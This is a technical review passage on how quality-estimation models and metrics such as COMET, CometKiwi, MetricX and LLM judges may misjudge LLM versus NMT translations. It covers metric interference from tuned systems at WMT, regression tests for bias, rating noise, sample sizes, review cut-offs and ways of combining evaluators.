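At WMT24, automatic metrics ranked a Tower-v2 system that used MBR with COMET first in all 11 language pairs, but human raters did not. The official automatic ranking combined MetricX with a larger version of CometKiwi and did not use COMET-22, so changing to related metrics did not remove the advantage. COMET-22 had learned from ratings of older translation systems, but tuning to it still helped an LLM reach the top of the automatic rankings.

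Indirect interference looks milder. Pombal and colleagues fine-tuned copies of Gemma 2B on 80,000 translation pairs chosen from a pool of 10 million, either at random or by a quality estimation (QE) model. The table shows the English–Chinese results.

| Training data chosen by | CometKiwi | MetricX, no reference (lower is better) | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | 67.8 | 3.93 | 24.4 |
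| CometKiwi | 73.0 | 2.59 | 26.6 |
| MetricX | 72.1 | 2.44 | 24.0 |

CometKiwi and MetricX each slightly favoured the system trained on its own selection, but most of the improvement over random selection appears on both metrics. The system trained on CometKiwi's selection also improved on chrF, so much of its gain is probably real, though there were no human ratings to confirm this.

Pombal and colleagues also tried to correct the inflated scores. Their method, MintAdjust, learns how COMET scores relate to other metrics' scores on translations that no metric helped to choose. It then uses the other metrics' scores to predict the COMET score the tuned system would have received without interference.

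In the main test, on pairs of systems that included Tower-v2, this raised SPA only from 0.8277 to 0.8278. Among the strongest systems, it rose from 0.678 to 0.685. A version with different inputs reached 0.866, but it was the best of many variants tried on the same data. Simply replacing COMET with MetricX or CometKiwi gave 0.822, so neither was better than the metric used for tuning.

### WMT25 without the metric-tuned systems

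Lavie and colleagues repeated their system-level analysis using only systems that were very unlikely to be tuned to a metric.

| Evaluator | SPA, all systems | SPA, selected systems |
|---|---|---|
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25, no reference | 0.681 | 0.747 |
| CometKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |
| Sentinel, translation only | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| GPT-4.1 as judge | 0.849 | 0.840 |

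After some systems were removed, COMET-22 and MetricX-25 agreed noticeably better with human raters and CometKiwi slightly better, while chrF and GPT-4.1 hardly changed. The effect on the excluded system pairs must have been larger than the averages suggest. If a language pair had 20 systems and the analysis removed six, 91 of the 190 system pairs would remain. COMET-22's SPA of 0.709 on all system pairs and 0.770 on the remaining ones would then imply only 0.65 on the 99 that included a removed system.

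The Sentinel model that sees only the translation improved most, although developers are unlikely to have tuned systems to it. It was trained on WMT ratings, as COMET and MetricX were, so tuned systems may produce smooth text that all these models score highly. That would fit the Chinese–English results of Kovacs and colleagues. But the removed systems may also have differed from the rest in size or quality. Removing an equal number of untuned systems of similar quality would show how much of the change comes from tuning.

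### What applies to CometKiwi

The self-ranking experiments don't apply to CometKiwi, because it doesn't produce translations. It is less clear whether they apply to MetricX-25, which is built on Gemma 3. One could test whether MetricX-25 scores Gemma translations too highly by comparing its scores with those of MetricX-24 on Gemma and non-Gemma translations that have equal human ratings.

Metric interference can affect any kind of system, including LLMs. An NMT system that reranks its candidates with CometKiwi will also get inflated CometKiwi scores, as the earlier experiments with COMET-QE showed. CometKiwi could therefore overrate an LLM tuned with it and underrate another LLM that translates more freely, and an average over both might show no bias.

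Interference can also lower rank agreement. Pombal and colleagues point out that a metric's scores correlate less with human judgments once the metric has influenced the translations. A low τ for a tuned LLM could therefore arise because tuning has already removed most of the errors CometKiwi can detect, rather than because LLM output is unfamiliar to CometKiwi.

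## Checking a predictor before using it on LLM translations

People use QE scores to rank systems, to choose among candidate translations and to decide which segments a person must review. A predictor can be good at one of these tasks and poor at another. For example, Lavie and colleagues found in 2025 that large LLM judges did best at ranking systems, while reference-based metrics did better on single segments.

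| Use | Most harmful fault | Direct check |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking systems | Level bias | Compare the score gap between systems with the gap in human ratings |
| Choosing among candidates | Poor ranking of one source's translations | Have people compare the chosen translation with the one you would otherwise use |
| Selecting segments for review | Poor ranking across sources, or a badly placed cut-off | Count the serious errors that escape review |

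### A test for bias on one's own texts

Checking a predictor for bias requires human ratings as well as its scores. If it scores LLM translations lower than NMT ones, it may be biased against them, or the LLM translations may really be worse.

The ratings should cover NMT and LLM translations of the same sources, drawn at random from the texts the predictor will score. Both translations should be segmented the same way. Raters shouldn't see the system names, and each rater should score both kinds of translation, so that a strict rater doesn't lower the scores of only one kind. Two people should rate each translation independently.

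One can then fit a regression that predicts the QE score Q:

Q = b₀ + b₁H + b₂L + b₃HL + error

H is the human rating minus 80, and L is 1 for an LLM translation and 0 for an NMT translation. The coefficient b₂ measures level bias. The interaction coefficient, b₃, measures how differently the score changes with quality for LLM translations than for NMT translations.

Suppose the fit gives b₀ = 0.75, b₁ = 0.006, b₂ = −0.03 and b₃ = −0.003. These numbers are invented. They imply the following average QE scores:

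| Human rating | NMT | LLM | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.63 | 0.66 | +0.03 |
| 70 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 80 | 0.75 | 0.72 | −0.03 |
| 90 | 0.81 | 0.75 | −0.06 |

At a rating of 80, the predictor scores an LLM translation 0.03 lower than an NMT translation with the same rating, which is the same drop as for an NMT translation rated 5 points worse. A 10-point increase in rating raises the predictor's score by 0.06 for the NMT system but only 0.03 for the LLM. Because of this interaction, the level bias depends on quality and changes sign at a rating of 70. It is therefore best to center the ratings by subtracting a value typical of the translations one actually uses.

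A predictor whose slope is half as steep on LLM output can still rank LLM translations just as well if its random errors there are also half as large, so the spread of the errors needs checking too. The shape of the relationship also needs checking, because QE scores may flatten out near the top of the scale for every system. If more of the LLM's translations fall in that range, a straight-line fit will show an interaction caused by the flattening rather than by the kind of system.

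### How noisy ratings imitate a bias

The simple regression assumes that human ratings measure quality perfectly. When they don't, a fair predictor can look biased.

Suppose that true quality has a standard deviation of 1 within each kind of system and that the LLM is better by 0.5 on average. The predictor outputs true quality plus random error, with no bias. The ratings have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that 60% of their variance within each kind of system reflects true quality. The noise flattens the fitted slope from 1 to 0.6. The regression therefore expects the LLM's better ratings to raise its QE scores by 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, but they are 0.5 higher. It attributes the remaining 0.2 to the kind of system, so the predictor appears to favour the LLM. In general,

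apparent bias = (1 − reliability) × difference in true quality

The same error can hide a real problem. A predictor that underrated this LLM by 0.2 would look perfectly fair.

Rating noise can also create a false interaction. If the LLM's true quality has a standard deviation of only 0.7 and the raters make errors of the same size as before, the reliability of its ratings falls to 0.42. The fitted slopes are then 0.60 for the NMT system and 0.42 for the LLM, although the predictor responds equally to both systems.

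A reliability of 0.6 is realistic. In *SSA-COMET* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two raters per language pair scored the same 300 translations in 13 pairs, all into African languages. The correlation between the two raters, which estimates the reliability of a single rating, ranged from 0.25 for English–Zulu to 0.76 for English–Twi, with a median of 0.57. These figures pool translations from several systems, so reliability within one kind of system could be lower.

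With two independent ratings, H₁ and H₂, one can estimate the slope without the noise:

slope = Cov(Q, H₂) / Cov(H₁, H₂)

The two raters' errors are unrelated, so they drop out of both covariances. In the example, the slope returns to 1 and the apparent bias to 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 0. Calculating the slope separately for each kind of system tests for an interaction. Averaging the two ratings is less effective, because it raises the reliability only from 0.6 to 0.75 and still leaves an apparent bias of 0.125. Neither method helps with errors the raters share, for instance if smooth wording leads both to miss the same mistranslation.

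Running the regression in the opposite direction is a useful second check. Von Däniken and colleagues predict human ratings from metric scores, and in that direction noise in the metric makes the better system look *under*rated. If both directions show a bias of the same sign, this kind of noise does not explain it.

### How many segments to rate

A difference in rank agreement takes a lot of data to detect. When two scores are unrelated, the sampling variance of τ is about 4/(9n) for n segments. Applying this to both systems, the number of segments needed from each to detect a gap of 0.06, the one Marmonier and colleagues found, is

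n ≈ 2 × (4/9) × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.06² ≈ 1,900

The 1.96 sets a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the gap if it exists. Detecting a gap half as large requires four times as many segments.

This figure is cautious because τ varies less between samples when it is well above zero. Using the same sources for both systems also reduces the number needed, since an unusually easy or hard sample then moves both values of τ in the same direction. If the two estimates then correlate at 0.3, about 1,350 sources are enough. Noisy ratings increase the number needed because they lower both values of τ and shrink the gap between them.

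The full test takes 7,600 individual ratings (1,900 sources, two systems and two raters), which few users can afford. Detecting a level bias takes far fewer. If the difference between the QE scores of a source's two translations, after allowing for their human ratings, has a standard deviation of 0.10, about 200 sources are enough to detect a level bias of 0.02.

Someone who uses only one LLM and one NMT system doesn't need to know whether a result holds for LLMs in general. Anyone who uses no NMT system can skip the bias test and check only whether the predictor works on their LLM's output.

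### Ranking systems with a few human ratings

For ranking, there is a way to keep using a biased metric without inheriting its bias. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* combines human ratings for some sources with metric scores for many more. The estimated human-rated lead of one system over another is

lead = λ × m_unrated + (h_rated − λ × m_rated)

Here m is the average lead according to the metric, h is the average lead according to human raters, and λ sets how much weight the metric gets.

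In an invented example, people rate the translations of 100 out of 1,000 sources. The metric scores the LLM 1 point below the NMT system on the 900 unrated sources and 2 points below it on the rated ones, where people score the LLM 3 points above. With λ = 1, the LLM's estimated lead is −1 + (3 + 2) = 4 points. The rated sources show that the metric underrates the LLM by about 5 points relative to the NMT system, and the formula adds this back.

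The estimate is unbiased for any fixed λ, as long as the rated sources are a random sample. In practice, one estimates the best λ from the data, and it falls towards zero if the metric is useless. The share of human ratings saved is roughly the squared correlation between the two sets of score differences, so a correlation of 0.5 saves only about a quarter of the ratings.

The paper tested the method on six WMT datasets from 2022 to 2024. Confidence intervals based only on GEMBA scores were very narrow but contained the true difference about 30% of the time, instead of the intended 95%. Intervals from the combined method contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone. For some pairs of Czech–Ukrainian systems, a test using human ratings for 80 sources was more likely to detect the better system than a test using MetricX-24 scores for 880 sources.

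Both systems should translate the same sources here too. When they translated different sources, the variance of the human comparison rose by an average of 16% to 181%, depending on the dataset.

### Choosing among candidates

If all the candidates come from one LLM, a constant penalty on LLM output doesn't affect which one the predictor chooses. The penalty matters when the predictor compares an NMT translation with an LLM translation. In the invented regression above, an LLM translation rated 90 gets the same QE score as an NMT translation rated 80, so the predictor would choose the worse one about half the time.

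A simple check is to ask people whether they prefer the predictor's choice or the translation one would otherwise have used, without saying which is which. About 200 comparisons are enough to detect a preference of 60% to 40%, not counting ties. A second automatic metric is a poor substitute because it may share the errors behind the predictor's choice.

Scoring candidate translations against each other may work better than scoring each one alone, but the evidence is weak. All three COMETpoly entries at WMT25 ranked systems better than CometKiwi did, and at least one of them compared alternative translations of the same source. But the entries were trained on newer ratings, which could also explain the improvement. Comparing candidates wouldn't remove an evaluator's preference for one kind of system, so sets that mix candidates from different kinds of systems still need the human check.

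### One cut-off for two systems

In this invented example, a person reviews every translation with a QE score below 0.70. Serious errors occur in 10% of the NMT translations and 5% of the LLM translations. Scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.65 and a standard deviation of 0.10 for translations with a serious error, and a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.08 for the rest. In the third row, every LLM score is 0.05 higher.

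| 1,000 translations | Reviewed | Serious errors missed | Error rate in unreviewed text |
|---|---|---|---|
| NMT system | 164 | 31 of 100 | 3.7% |
| LLM, scored fairly | 135 | 15 of 50 | 1.8% |
| LLM, scored 0.05 too high | 54 | 25 of 50 | 2.6% |

The first two rows differ even though the predictor is fair, because the LLM makes fewer errors. In the third row, half of the LLM's serious errors go unreviewed. But its unreviewed text still contains fewer errors than the NMT system's, so someone who monitors only the final error rate might never notice the bias.

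Separate cut-offs solve this problem. With a cut-off of 0.75 for the overrated LLM, the results return to those in the second row. But if the predictor can't tell good LLM translations from bad ones, a higher cut-off catches more errors only by sending more translations to review.

Setting a cut-off requires checking some translations above it. If a reviewer checks 300 of these, chosen at random, and finds no serious errors, we can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the translations above the cut-off contain one.

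The closest evidence for adjusting scores by group comes from a comparison of languages. *XQ-MEval* (2026) used GPT-4o to insert major errors into human translations from English into nine languages, and native speakers removed unsuitable examples. Translations with the same number of errors received different metric scores depending on the language, and scores fell at different rates as errors were added. These differences correspond to b₂ and b₃, with language as the group. Normalising the scores separately for each language made them more comparable.

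Adjusting scores so that NMT systems and LLMs have the same average would erase any real difference in quality between them. *XQ-MEval* avoids this problem because the number of errors in each translation is known. The same approach would provide a simple first test of sensitivity. One could insert similar errors into NMT and LLM translations that raters found faultless, then measure how far the scores fall. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than the ones LLMs actually make.

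### Reviewing translations from Pali

*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (Metzger, 2026) shows how such a review might work when every translation comes from an LLM. Metzger had DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen 3.6 Plus and Grok 4.3 translate 15,493 passages of Buddhist scripture from Pali into English. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then scored a sample of 3,000 translations from 0 to 100 without a reference translation. Metzger deliberately included many risky passages in the sample.

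Reviewing the 10% with the lowest average scores would have caught 81.6% of the major errors. But the same three judges also labeled those errors, this time with a published English translation to consult, so part of this success could come from the judges agreeing with their own scores.

Metzger, who has formal training in Pali, labelled another set of 500 translations by hand. Reviewing the lowest-scoring 10% of these caught only 47.3% of the major errors. The figure is low mostly because the set contained 91 major errors, so reviewing 50 translations could catch at most 55% of them. Of those 50, 43 did contain a major error. A fairer comparison is how often a translation with a major error gets a worse score than one without. That fell only from 97.0% to 92.4%, on a set chosen to include difficult cases.

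With a fixed cut-off, the review workload depends on the set of translations. In the study, flagging every translation that any judge scored at 60 or below selected 4.5% of the 3,000 translations but 22.2% of the 500. A team with limited time may prefer to review a fixed share, starting with the lowest scores.

In the larger sample, the judges found major errors in 3% of DeepSeek's translations, 6% of Grok's and 12% of Qwen's. The predictors separated translations with major errors from the rest about equally well for all three systems, but using the same cut-off for each would still leave them with different error rates. Each system should therefore have its own cut-off, rather than one shared by all LLMs.

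Results were worse when the judges were no stronger than the translators. A panel of models from the translators' own class, none scoring its own output, caught 61.4% of the major errors at the same 10%. Someone who translates with the best available model may have no stronger model to use as a judge.

Looking at the source before translating can also help. Reviewing the 20% of passages with the rarest and least formulaic Pali would have caught an estimated 49% of major errors. But adding this measure to the strong judges' scores made the ranking worse.

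In a small trial, a cut-down version of CometKiwi ranked the translations almost at random. This is weak evidence that it misjudges LLM output in particular, because Pali is very different from the languages CometKiwi was trained on and the study had no NMT translations for comparison.

### Combining different evaluators

Using several unrelated evaluators is a popular safeguard. WMT25 did this in AutoRank, the automatic ranking that Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025), in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, describe. For most languages with references, it combines five evaluators from three families:

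- GPT-4.1 and Command A as LLM judges, without a reference
- MetricX-24 and XCOMET, with a reference
- CometKiwi-XL, a QE model

For each evaluator, AutoRank subtracts the median system's score from every system's score and divides by the distance between the best score and the 25th percentile, so that a few very poor systems don't distort the scale. It then averages each system's five results with equal weights and converts the averages to a scale on which 1 is best.

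The evaluators can disagree sharply, as they did for English into Egyptian Arabic:

| System | CometKiwi-XL | GPT-4.1 as judge | Command A as judge | AutoRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 0.658 | 75.0 | 76.3 | 1.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.552 | 84.5 | 79.5 | 5.6 |
| ONLINE-B | 0.627 | 67.4 | 70.4 | 6.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.534 | 84.1 | 78.4 | 6.5 |
| NLLB | 0.499 | 51.2 | 53.9 | 18.0 |

CometKiwi-XL scored Gemini and GPT-4.1 far below ONLINE-B, while both judges scored them far above it. Self-preference can't fully explain GPT-4.1's high score, because Command A also scored it near the top. A more likely explanation is that the judges' prompt names the target language, whereas CometKiwi's input doesn't specify which kind of Arabic is wanted. CometKiwi may have given higher scores to systems that wrote Modern Standard Arabic. It also scored NLLB below both LLMs, so it doesn't simply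 score NMT output higher.

AutoRank places Gemini and GPT-4.1 between the two verdicts, but that doesn't show which verdict is right. Averaging removes errors only if the evaluators make different ones. If five equally accurate evaluators have independent errors, the error variance of their average is 20% of a single evaluator's. If their errors correlate at 0.5, it is 60%. Kocmi and colleagues acknowledge that scores from learned metrics correlate highly, and that some contestants had tuned their systems to the LLM judge. It is probably more useful to treat disagreement between evaluator families as a sign of where to collect human ratings than to average it away.

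WMT has since reduced its reliance on automatic scores. In 2025, the organisers used AutoRank to help decide which systems people would rate. For WMT26, they announced that they would publish no preliminary automatic ranking and that people would rate every system except obviously broken ones.

A team can add an LLM judge at low cost and without sending texts to an outside company. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues found that open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters agreed with human rankings of translation systems better than traditional neural metrics did. Their prompt also has the model list errors and suggest corrections, which a reviewer can check.

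### Training on newer ratings

If unfamiliar output is part of the problem, training predictors on ratings of LLM translations should help. The SSA-COMET models were trained on older WMT ratings plus about 50,000 new ones, which cover translations by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5 as well as NLLB, M2M-100 (another NMT model) and Google Translate. They clearly outperformed AfriCOMET, an earlier metric for African languages. The version that uses a reference translation also correlated better with human ratings than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 did as judges, and about as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro.

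The new ratings added African languages as well as LLM translations, so either could explain the improvement. Researchers could use the data Li and colleagues released to separate the two effects. They could train one version of the predictor only on the new ratings of NLLB and M2M-100, and another on the same number of ratings from all six systems, with the same languages in both. If the second version improved more on LLM translations than on NMT ones, the newer systems in its training data would be the likely reason.
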